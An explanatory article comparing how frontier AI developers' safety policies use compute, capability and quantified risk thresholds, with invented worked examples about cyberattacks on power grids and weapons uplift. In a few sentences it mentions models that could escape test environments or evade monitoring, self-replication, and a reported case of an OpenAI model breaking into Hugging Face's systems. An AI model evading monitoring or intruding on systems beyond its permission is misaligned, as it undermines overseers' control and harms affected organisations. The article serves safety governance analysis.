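# Capability thresholds and risk thresholds in AI developers' safety policies

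## What a threshold in a safety policy does

A safety framework is a document in which a frontier AI company sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its own models. Frontier AI means general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. The first frameworks appeared in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and by December 2025 twelve companies had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the research organisation that first proposed the idea. The frameworks have different titles (Responsible Scaling Policy at Anthropic, Preparedness Framework at OpenAI, Frontier Safety Framework at Google DeepMind), and much of their content also differs.

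Most of these policies rely on thresholds. A threshold is a point, set in advance, at which the developer must do more than before, such as strengthen its safeguards or halt training. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, gives two reasons for setting thresholds early. Safeguards against the most serious kinds of misuse can take a long time to build, so a developer has to know what it will need well before release. A developer that hasn't set thresholds in advance may also end up deciding case by case, which makes it hard to weigh a model's benefits against its risks.

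### The decisions at stake

A framework can govern whether a company continues training a model, uses it internally on a large scale, or gives outsiders access. The cybersecurity rules in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cover all three decisions and set two capability levels. A model reaches "High" if it removes bottlenecks that now keep attackers from working at scale, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches "Critical" if, given tools but no human help, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and turn them into working attacks, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against such targets from a broad instruction.

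At High, OpenAI must tighten its security controls, have safeguards against misuse ready before external release, and have safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour ready before large-scale internal use. The last requirement exists because a model that could escape its test environment or evade monitoring software could also undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The duties differ by field. A model that reaches High in "AI self-improvement", the ability to speed up AI research, triggers only the security controls.

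The rule on development became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra might meet the Critical threshold. The company was already rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. METR found that nine of the twelve policies include conditions for halting release and eight include conditions for halting development.

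### Risk, safeguards and residual risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Likelihood is how probable the harm is, usually over a period such as a year. Severity is how bad it would be, in deaths, injuries or money. Either can be expressed as a number, a range or a word like "likely".

Developers have been more willing to quantify severity than likelihood. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian law and the European Union's code of practice, has a much lower bar. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.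 Neither definition includes a figure for likelihood, so neither amounts to a limit on risk. The definitions are also only loosely linked to the thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' policies, gives OpenAI only partial credit for its definition of severe harm, on the ground that the company does not explicitly tie its capability thresholds to it.

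Safeguards are measures that lower risk, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring for misuse, restricting access, and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Under its governance framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that reduce the risk. If the residual risk is acceptable with a safety margin, the company may approve continued development, internal use and release. For example, OpenAI has applied a margin by treating a model as over a threshold when the company could not rule out that the model had crossed it, even without direct evidence that it had.

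### Compute, capability and risk as measures

A developer or regulator can state a threshold in terms of training compute, capability or risk. One scenario that can illustrate all three is a criminal group breaking into a regional electricity company's network and cutting the power to a city.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. A compute threshold might read: *a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations must test whether it can help to attack electricity networks.* Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, a thousand chips would need about a year to reach 10^25. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model above that threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. A developer can estimate compute before training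 begins, and the firm that rents out the chips can check the figure without learning how the model works.

Compute is only an indirect indicator of the risk of a harm such as the blackout, though. Some models above a compute threshold pose little danger, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Improvements after the main training run can also add as much capability as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute would. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and advise against using it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs.

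A capability threshold specifies a level of model ability at which a developer must act. For example, a policy might require misuse safeguards before release if a model can carry out an attack on a well-defended electricity network without human help, from the first break-in to control of the switches. Testers can check for this ability on a simulated network, but only once there is a model to test. The ability is closely related to the harm, because an attacker who lacks these skills can get them from the model. But the risk of a blackout also depends on other factors, and Koessler and colleagues list the number of malicious actors, their resources, their willingness to use the model, and how well society has prepared.

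A risk threshold limits the harm itself. For example, a developer might commit not to release a model that would add more than $100 million a year to the expected damage from attacks on electricity companies. Such a limit accounts for everything that affects the outcome, and it can use the same unit for cyberattacks and biological weapons. But no test can measure the figure, so somebody has to estimate it. The Frontier Model Forum says this is difficult because historical data is lacking, unprecedented failures are possible, and interactions between people and technology are hard to model. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the ideal measure in theory, but in 2024 they called the estimates "still highly unreliable".

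Each step from compute to capability to risk brings the threshold closer to what people care about but makes it harder to tell whether a model has crossed it. Actual policies do not always fit one of these types. A model crosses Google DeepMind's cyber threshold if it gives enough uplift in high-impact cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that comes from using a model. The threshold is therefore worded in terms of risk, but it gives no number. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, class it as outcome-based and OpenAI's cyber threshold as capability-based, and conclude that the same model could reach OpenAI's High level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold. Meta has used thresholds that start from a catastrophic outcome and depend on whether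 the model would uniquely enable a scenario leading to it. Labels can also mislead, as when OpenAI's 2023 policy used the term "risk thresholds" for what were, by the definitions here, capability thresholds.

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed that AI companies agree on shared limits to how capable models may become relative to people. They suggested tracking capability with another measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is a broad measure of ability that is not tied to a particular harm, so it would fall somewhere between compute and a test of hacking skill. The proposal does not set a level for the first limit, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, and does not name anyone to check compliance.

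### A formula for added risk

A simple formula makes it easier to see what each kind of threshold covers:

**added risk = N × (p1 − p0) × (1 − s) × H**

It gives the expected extra harm per year from one kind of attack. The values below are invented for the electricity scenario.

| Term | Meaning | Example | What a capability test contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Attempts a year | 200 | Nothing |
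| p0 | Chance that an attempt succeeds without the model | 1% | Something, if testers also observe people working without the model |
| p1 | Chance that it succeeds with the model, before safeguards | 4% | Much of the evidence |
| s | Share of the model's help that safeguards stop | 80% | Nothing; this takes separate tests of the safeguards |
| H | Harm from one successful attack | $50 million | Nothing |

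The model raises the chance of success by three percentage points, so 200 attempts a year would lead to six more successful attacks. Safeguards stop 80% of these additional attacks, leaving 1.2 a year and an added risk of $60 million a year. This is within the $100 million limit in the example above. Without safeguards, the added risk would be $300 million a year, so the developer could release the model only if its safeguards stopped at least two thirds of the additional attacks.

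Now suppose that twice as many groups make the attempt. N rises to 400 and the added risk becomes $120 million, which exceeds the limit, although the model's score on every capability test is unchanged. The same happens if users find a way around the safeguards and s drops to 50%: the added risk is then $150 million. Neither change would affect whether the model crosses a capability threshold. Whoever wrote the threshold must have had some view of N and H, since otherwise they would have had no reason to worry about the capability, but that view is usually unstated. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers' risk modelling seemed to focus mostly on whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and much less on how likely that was.

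Even p1 does not come directly from a test, because it depends on the attacker and the target. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises industry thresholds for often leaving open whether the user is a novice or an expert. Anterola and colleagues draw on trials in which AI agents work through a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, and they warn that success there is not a direct estimate of success in real cybercrime. A model's ability can also grow after the test as people build better tools around it, which is why OpenAI treats a one-time measurement as a lower bound.

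Setting p0 requires the developer to choose a baseline. Because the formula subtracts p0, the result is a marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds relative to that baseline. OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and Google DeepMind's uses a world without generative AI. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, most frameworks compare a new model with the current state of the art, which can include other AI models. If a rival's model already gives attackers a 3% chance of success and the developer uses that as p0, the added risk in the example falls from $60 million to $20 million, even though the new model is just as capable.

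The formula simplifies in two ways that matter later. It holds N and H constant, as if a model could only make attacks more successful. But a model that automates attacks will probably increase their number, and this is the very thing OpenAI's High threshold is about. Anterola and colleagues use a more general version, in which all three quantities may change: attempts times success rate times harm with AI, minus the same product without it. Suppose the model doubles attempts from 200 to 400 and no safeguards are in place. The general version gives $700 million a year, where the simple one, with N held at 200, gives $300 million. (Their version also handles access differently. It multiplies the result by a factor set at 1 for a model open to the public through an online interface, lower for restricted access and possibly higher for a model whose weights anyone can download.)

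The other simplification is that H is an average. An added risk of $60 million a year could mean slightly more than one $50 million attack every year, or a 6% yearly chance of one attack costing $1 billion. Many people would find the second worse. A risk threshold can allow for this by setting a separate maximum likelihood for each level of severity, as regulators in other fields commonly do for deaths.

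### The dispute

The disagreement is over whether a developer should commit in advance to a level of p1, a ceiling on the whole product, or a way of arguing about the product for each model. Most developers base their frameworks on capability thresholds, which the Frontier Model Forum regards as an effective compromise. Critics from risk management want quantified limits on risk, like those that nuclear and aviation regulators set. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk limits, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. The third option is to judge each model's risk in a written argument backed by evidence. Anthropic once built its policy around capability thresholds, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now centres on documents called Risk Reports. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI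 training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI hopes that this documentation will in time develop into full safety cases, the structured arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use.

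## The case for thresholds based on capabilities

Most frontier developers organise their safety frameworks around a conditional promise. The developer names an ability that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards that such a model would need, and promises to hold the model back until the safeguards are in place. Holden Karnofsky, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, called these promises if-then commitments. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) finds the same structure in METR's 2023 proposal and in the first policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By December 2025, nine of the twelve published frameworks contained capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

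The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two tests in sequence. The developer first asks whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if the model had no safeguards. If so, the developer asks whether its safeguards make release or further training acceptable, so a model that crosses a threshold may still be released. Much of the case for capability thresholds rests on this order, because the developer can answer the first question without estimating how likely a disaster is.

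### Levels at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Before 2026, Anthropic matched capability thresholds to packages of safeguards called AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards. In version 1 of its policy, from September 2023, the levels also classified models, and Anthropic committed to particular tests. Version 2, from October 2024, used the levels only for safeguards and replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. The default package, ASL-2, included security good enough to stop most opportunistic thieves and training the model to refuse harmful requests. By May 2025, Anthropic had four thresholds that required more than ASL-2, two for weapons of mass destruction and two for the automation of AI research. It had none for cyberattacks because it did not yet know where to set one.

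OpenAI applies its High and Critical levels in three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented pathways. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering or synthesis process with laboratory tools and no human intervention.

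OpenAI sets thresholds for a risk area only if it meets five conditions. The area must have an identifiable causal path to harm and tests that closely track the danger. The harm must be severe in scale, impossible without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its safety framework in 2025 because it did not meet these conditions.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff trace the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then define the level as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels", lower thresholds for significant risks that can appear before a model reaches a critical level.

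### One biological threshold from start to finish

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy contains a threshold, CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It addresses a scenario in which someone without specialist training uses a model to build a weapon that previously required experts. Anthropic was concerned that this could "greatly increase the number of actors who could cause this sort of damage", and saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate.

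Anthropic derived a capability from this scenario. A model crosses the CBRN-3 threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (such as an undergraduate science degree) to "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons". Anthropic compared what such people could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources available in 2023. It assumed that they had funding and up to a year, but started without specialised expertise.

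The policy required new tests whenever a model became "notably more capable" than the last one tested. This meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, or six months' worth of better finetuning, prompting and similar techniques. Testers had to use versions of the model without safety training, since a real attacker might steal the weights or bypass the refusals. They also had to consider the tools, finetuning and expert prompting that such an attacker could afford. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that, for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, tested whether it could automate acquiring pathogens, and scored it on a public biology benchmark. Google DeepMind calls its tests early-warning evaluations and gives each critical level an "alert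 threshold", meant to flag a model that might reach the level before the next full assessment.

Anthropic placed the burden of proof on itself. It had to show that the model was unlikely to reach CBRN-3, even after improvements that a moderately resourced group could make. Otherwise, it had to treat the model as if it had reached that threshold. The evidence went into a Capability Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision and had to share it with the board before release. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a similar report and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide.

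A model that passed the CBRN-3 threshold needed ASL-3 safeguards. To meet the deployment standard, Anthropic had to show through simulated attacks that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from the model. It also had to be able to find and fix any breach quickly. To meet the security standard, it had to protect the weights against criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, ordinary insiders and untargeted hacking by states. The standard did not cover states that target Anthropic specifically, because a follow-up assessment should confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm. That assessment checked that the model was far enough below the next threshold, CBRN-4. A model reaches CBRN-4 if it can raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the standard of a world-class state weapons programme.

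Once the two executives accepted that the safeguards met the standard, Anthropic could release the model. If the company could not meet the standard immediately, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers. If it could not do that either, it had to replace a released model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It also had to pause training of any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security standard was in place.

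### Advantages over estimating risk directly

A developer can test a model repeatedly before release, but it has no comparable way to find out how many people will try to build a biological weapon next year. Supporters of capability thresholds therefore want decisions to depend on the part of the risk that developers can observe. Even this part is hard to measure well. OpenAI describes its automated tests as proxies for the capability, so its advisory group can ask for slower studies, such as laboratory work or probing by human experts, before deciding.

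Other people can also repeat a capability test. A second team with access to a model can check whether it finds unknown software flaws, whereas a second panel of experts estimating the probability of an attack can only add more opinions. Before deploying its Astra model, OpenAI planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations evaluate its cyber capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). But outsiders can only repeat a test if the developer lets them. In its framework, OpenAI promises outside evaluation only where it thinks a release warrants it and such evaluation is "available and feasible". A critique of Google DeepMind's current policy, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, likewise finds that the policy relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

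Capability thresholds also let people agree on a rule without agreeing on a probability. Suppose one biologist puts the yearly chance that a novice attempts an attack at 1 in 100, and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. All else being equal, their estimates of added risk will differ by a factor of a hundred, and under a numerical risk limit they may reach opposite decisions about the same model. Yet both could accept that a model able to guide a science graduate through making a pathogen should not be released without safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum notes that risk figures for frontier AI, where they exist, often come from consulting experts, and that risk limits would require a difficult discussion among many parties about what harm to accept in return for what benefit.

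This advantage is only partial, because somebody still has to choose the level. In a footnote to CBRN-3, Anthropic said it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". Its choice of significant help for graduates, rather than slight help for anyone, still reflects an unstated view of the danger.

A more practical argument is that some safeguards take a long time to build, so work on them needs to start early. Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks, and a company cannot recruit and organise that many people just before a launch. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the if-then structure keeps developers from investing in protection too soon or starting too late.

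The frameworks support this argument less well at their upper levels. In May 2025 Anthropic had not described what ASL-4 would involve. OpenAI's April 2025 framework contained no safeguards standard for Critical models, and the company expected to update the document before any model reached that level. Sixteen months later it was still rewriting the framework when it found that Astra might already have reached the Critical level. Google DeepMind says it may wait until a model reaches a given level before choosing specific safeguards, because it cannot always foresee what will suit models beyond the current frontier.

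Supporters also expect a rule written before the model exists to hold up better under commercial pressure than a judgment made at launch, when the company has already spent the money and competitors may be close behind. OpenAI's handling of Astra offers some evidence for this. Once the company could not rule out that the model was Critical, it paused any Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules, Help Net Security reported. Later in August 2026 it disclosed a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, the first to do so.

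The threshold gave the company a reason to take these burdensome steps, but not the only one. Another OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI described its measures as part of a wider tightening of standards.

A developer can also change its own rule. In 2024 Anthropic turned its threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running, into a checkpoint that led only to further testing and preparation. It explained that the level of ability it had first chosen would not require ASL-3 safeguards. In 2026 it rewrote the policy around risk reports. Publishing a threshold does not prevent such changes, but it makes them visible, and critics can ask the company to justify them.

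### Whether the wording can bind a developer

A threshold restrains a company only if people can tell when a model has crossed it. Several critics whose work Pistillo reviews think the wording is too loose for this. One of them, Titus, pointed out that reasonable observers could disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" covers in OpenAI's 2023 framework. In its guidance for developers, the British government had suggested a stricter test, under which several observers with the same information should reach the same verdict on whether a model has met the threshold.

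OpenAI's 2025 version is more specific because it states who gets the help, what kind of threat is involved and which tools to judge the model against. The table compares it with three other biological thresholds.

| Policy | Who gets help | How much help | With what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background | "Significantly help" | Making or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | Online resources of 2023 |
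| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 (2025) | Actors with low to medium resources | Enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A set of reference scenarios | A world without generative AI |
| Microsoft, High (one of two routes) | People of medium skill, such as science graduates | "Meaningful uplift" | Developing and delivering a known threat | Tools and information now available |

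The policies are fairly clear about who receives the help and what the comparison is, but not about how much help counts. For example, the wording leaves it unclear whether a model that raises a graduate's chance of success from 1% to 2% has given "meaningful" assistance. Anthropic's text is also inconsistent. The summary of CBRN-3 refers to making or obtaining a weapon *and* deploying it, while the detailed version in the appendix refers to obtaining, producing *or* deploying one. A model that helps with production but not with deployment would meet the threshold in the appendix, but arguably not the one in the summary.

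Developers reply that exact wording has drawbacks. Anthropic named its tests in advance in version 1 of its policy but stopped doing so in version 2. It explained that predefined tests can miss new dangers or stop a model well short of the level that matters, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Microsoft similarly defends its qualitative thresholds because they allow flexibility while the science is young. On this view, the threshold should describe the concern in general terms, and the details belong in documents that the company can revise. Anthropic kept a confidential list of specific weapons-related abilities that would lead it to strengthen safeguards, and planned to share it with government AI safety institutes. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have crossed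 the line, but it also uses its judgment of all the evidence to make the final decision.

Anthropic's burden of proof partly answers the critics. If the company had to treat doubtful cases as having crossed the threshold, a vague threshold would tend to trigger safeguards too early. But the company also decided which cases were doubtful, and where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, the judgment of the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer prevailed. The public also cannot use a confidential list to check the result, even though the list may guide staff well.

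The safeguards have a similar gap. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, objects that the framework doesn't specify the required level of assurance and so "isn't much of a commitment". Pistillo would keep the if-then structure but have standards bodies define the content. Companies would then test for a common list of "precursory capabilities", the components of a dangerous ability, instead of each using its own broad description. This would make policies easier to compare, though somebody would still have to decide how many components together are dangerous.

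### Possible harm and likely harm

A threshold could be precise without reflecting how likely the harm is. As in the electricity example, the number of people who would attempt an attack does not affect whether a model crosses CBRN-3. Critics conclude that such thresholds show only that a catastrophe is possible. A company using them could therefore spend heavily on unlikely dangers, or overlook a common one that requires less capability.

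The Frontier Model Forum accepts part of this description and defends it. Its report reserves frontier frameworks for harms that are severe, follow a credible path, go beyond what existing tools allow, and may be sudden or irreversible. A risk can be credible even if it is unlikely, and the Forum argues that potential catastrophes justify attention to low-probability scenarios. Evidence that an attack is likely might not appear until the first one happens. The Forum also concedes that developers have limited evidence about these paths to harm and must avoid being too speculative.

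Developers consider likelihood both when they choose thresholds and after a model crosses one. Anthropic chose CBRN-3 partly because more people would be able to carry out attacks. OpenAI justifies its High biological level on the grounds that terror attacks with known agents could become more likely and more frequent. Once a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI commits to evaluating "the likelihood that severe harms could actually occur" in the planned deployment, taking its safeguards into account. Google DeepMind considers how widely it will deploy the model, how well the safeguards work, what other public models can do and how often related events have happened.

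These replies answer the charge that developers ignore likelihood, but developers still treat it unevenly. A model below every threshold doesn't go through the second assessment. Google DeepMind deems it acceptable, reasoning that it should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. This is a judgment about only p1 in the formula for added risk, and a model that gives slightly less help to far more people could add just as much risk. The tracked capability levels introduced in 2026 narrow this gap by bringing some less capable models under review. For models above a threshold, the remaining difficulty is deciding how far to reduce the risk. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk and Google DeepMind requires an "acceptable level", but neither company attaches a probability to those words.

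## The case for quantified limits on risk

Risk management specialists object to phrases like "sufficiently minimize" and "acceptable level" because nobody can check whether a company has complied with them. In aviation and nuclear power, regulators set limits on how often disasters may happen, and engineers have to show that their designs stay within those limits. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, argues that AI developers should work in a similar way. It criticises developers' policies for rarely referring to the risk management literature, lacking a well-defined risk tolerance, seldom quantifying risk, and not searching systematically for new risks. Its main concern is the missing tolerance, because without a fixed ceiling, risk can keep rising as models improve and safeguards fall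 further behind.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, agree that safety practices for frontier AI often conflict with established risk management. One reason, they say, is that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models and the technology changes too quickly for a stable scientific consensus to form, neither of which is the developers' fault. However, the critics are not independent of each other, because Papadatos co-wrote both of these papers, as well as the memo on risk tiers and the study of developers' policies discussed below.

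### SaferAI's scheme

A developer following SaferAI's scheme first states its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity over a period, such as "less than X% chance of $Y million in economic damage per year". If the severity is hard to quantify, the developer can describe a scenario and quantify only its probability. The paper's example is a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the tolerance, but want developers to set and publish their own until regulators do.

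A company can divide the total risk tolerance among different dangers. If it wants to improve its model's coding ability, it might allocate much of the tolerance to the risk of cyberattacks, which leaves less for other dangers.

Next, the developer builds risk models, which break each path to harm into steps and estimate the probability or size of each. Campos and colleagues borrow two techniques from nuclear power and aviation. An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows the possible consequences, while a fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to its causes. Much of the evidence would come from expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for probabilities. For example, a panel could decide which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal gang's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points.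 A test of those tasks would have a clearer real-world meaning than ordinary benchmarks do. Papadatos reports that SaferAI has since built nine probabilistic models of AI-enabled cyberattacks.

The developer then turns the tolerance into pairs of measurable thresholds. One half of each pair is a *key risk indicator*, a measurable sign of danger. The most important of these is the model's capability, so the scheme keeps the if-then structure of existing policies. Other risk indicators track the outside world, such as how much criminals are using language models. The other half is a *key control indicator*, which measures how well the safeguards work. Campos and colleagues describe three kinds:

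- Containment indicators measure how hard the model is to steal.
- Deployment indicators measure how well safeguards hold up in use, for example by counting how many times a month users get round them.
- Assurance indicators measure the evidence that a model capable of serious harm will not cause it. Campos and colleagues noted in early 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated a method that gave strong assurance for large language models.

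Once a model reaches the risk threshold, the developer has to meet the matching control threshold or pause development. Developers can do most of the preparation before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to cut corners. They can use scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, to predict which thresholds the model will reach. During training they still have to measure the indicators and look for dangers that the risk models don't cover.

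### One pair of thresholds

The paper includes one complete pair, which it labels fictional. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a public benchmark of hacking tasks, the developer must protect it to security level 3. That protection is supposed to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Level 3 comes from a RAND report on protecting model weights and is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders.

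Campos and colleagues don't show the calculation behind this pair, but invented figures can illustrate how it might work. Suppose that criminals who stole a model with this score would have a 5% chance of causing that much damage within a year. Suppose also that the yearly chance of theft is 40% at security level 2 and 10% at level 3. Multiplying the chance of theft by the chance of damage gives the residual risk at each level.

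| Model and security | Chance of theft | Chance of damage after theft | Residual risk per year | Within the 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on Cybench, level 2 | 40% | 5% | 2% | No |
| 60% on Cybench, level 3 | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | Yes |
| More capable model, level 3 | 10% | 20% | 2% | No |

Choosing any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determines the third. With a 1% limit and level 3 security, for example, the developer can accept a model whose theft would lead to at most a 10% chance of the damage. It would then have to work out which Cybench score corresponds to that 10%. Campos and colleagues expect developers to set capability limits this way often, because few safeguards exist against the worst risks and capability is the main thing a developer can adjust.

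The table covers only theft. People could also misuse the model through the company's normal service, and that risk would have to fit within the same 1%.

The hardest number to obtain is the chance of damage after a theft, because no benchmark measures it. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that linking capabilities to risks in this way "remains challenging", and that current methods cannot rigorously show that a control threshold keeps risk below the tolerance. When SaferAI announced the framework, it said it had not yet made the scheme "fully adequate", to keep it readable for people in AI. The scheme therefore explains what a developer would need to know but doesn't supply most of it.

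### Risk tiers

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of experts organised by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. SaferAI's scheme has a single ceiling, whereas risk tiers sort models by expected harm into categories such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable". Each tier comes with safeguards chosen in advance. If safeguards can't bring a model down to an acceptable tier, the developer should not deploy it.

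The tiers account for both likelihood and severity. In one of the memo's examples, an 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the minor harm and a 5% chance of the serious harm might both be unacceptable. This avoids the problem with average harm in the formula for added risk.

A model can also move up a tier without becoming more capable, for example if a skilled new group of attackers appears or someone discovers a new way around the safeguards. Unlike a capability threshold, a tier system would therefore reflect the doubling of attackers in the electricity example, as long as someone keeps the estimate of their number up to date. Caputo and colleagues suggest that governments may be better placed than AI companies to do this.

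The memo does not require numbers for every risk. It describes cyberattacks as a promising area for them, because the field has established methods and existing reporting systems would pick up many attacks. AI is also likely to cause smaller cyber incidents before larger ones, and forecasters could learn from these. Loss of control over an AI system is harder to quantify because the possible outcomes vary so much, and damage to fundamental rights may not be quantifiable at all. Where numbers don't work, Caputo and colleagues recommend basing the tiers on scenarios. The highest tier would represent the full scenario, and lower tiers would represent parts of it. They would use capability tiers, the method most developers rely on, only where scenarios also fail.

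Since estimates will always contain errors, the memo adds a safety buffer to each tier so that a borderline model isn't placed in too low a tier. The buffer should be larger where measurement is less reliable and where the potential harm is greater.

Caputo and colleagues also describe two ways of choosing safeguards. A regulator could require specific safeguards for each tier, or companies could choose their own as long as the total risk falls far enough. The second option lets companies compare safeguards by cost. In an invented example, a new refusal technique reduces the dangerous help that users can extract by 10% and costs $500,000. The company could compare this with what the same money would achieve elsewhere. This practical advantage of quantifying risk depends on measuring each safeguard's effect. Caputo and colleagues think fixed requirements may be better while the science is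 immature, or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost against risk.

### The Berkeley recommendations

At the Seoul summit, companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley (2025), offers guidance on setting these thresholds. It covers more kinds of harm than most developers do, including discrimination, toxic content and socioeconomic disruption as well as weapons and cyberattacks. The paper argues that concentrating on single catastrophes neglects harms that build up gradually as more people use AI.

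Like SaferAI, they want to combine likelihood with severity. But they doubt that estimates for rare or unprecedented events can produce a clear threshold, and expect "a very broad plausible range" instead. They therefore recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety.

Raman and colleagues say that when the confidence interval from an experiment includes the threshold, the result should lead to further work with a larger sample. For example, a developer might decide that a model may raise novices' success rate at a dangerous task by at most 10 percentage points, and a trial might find an increase of 6, with a confidence interval from 1 to 11. The average is below the threshold, but the upper end of the interval is above it.

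They also recommend wide safety margins, especially for models whose weights anyone will be able to download. For these, a developer might set the threshold halfway to the ability of a human expert. Some thresholds should ignore safeguards, because attackers can easily bypass or remove almost all of them. SaferAI's scheme, by contrast, gives a developer credit for safeguards it can show are effective.

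Despite this interest in likelihood, the thresholds Raman and colleagues propose for weapons and cyberattacks contain no probabilities. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model exceeds the threshold if it is "substantially more useful" for malicious purposes than sources such as the scientific literature. This is close to the capability thresholds developers already use. Ideally, they would add an explicit tolerance and estimates of likelihood. One of Raman and colleagues' templates refers to a "z% increase in the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios", but nobody has yet set a value for z.

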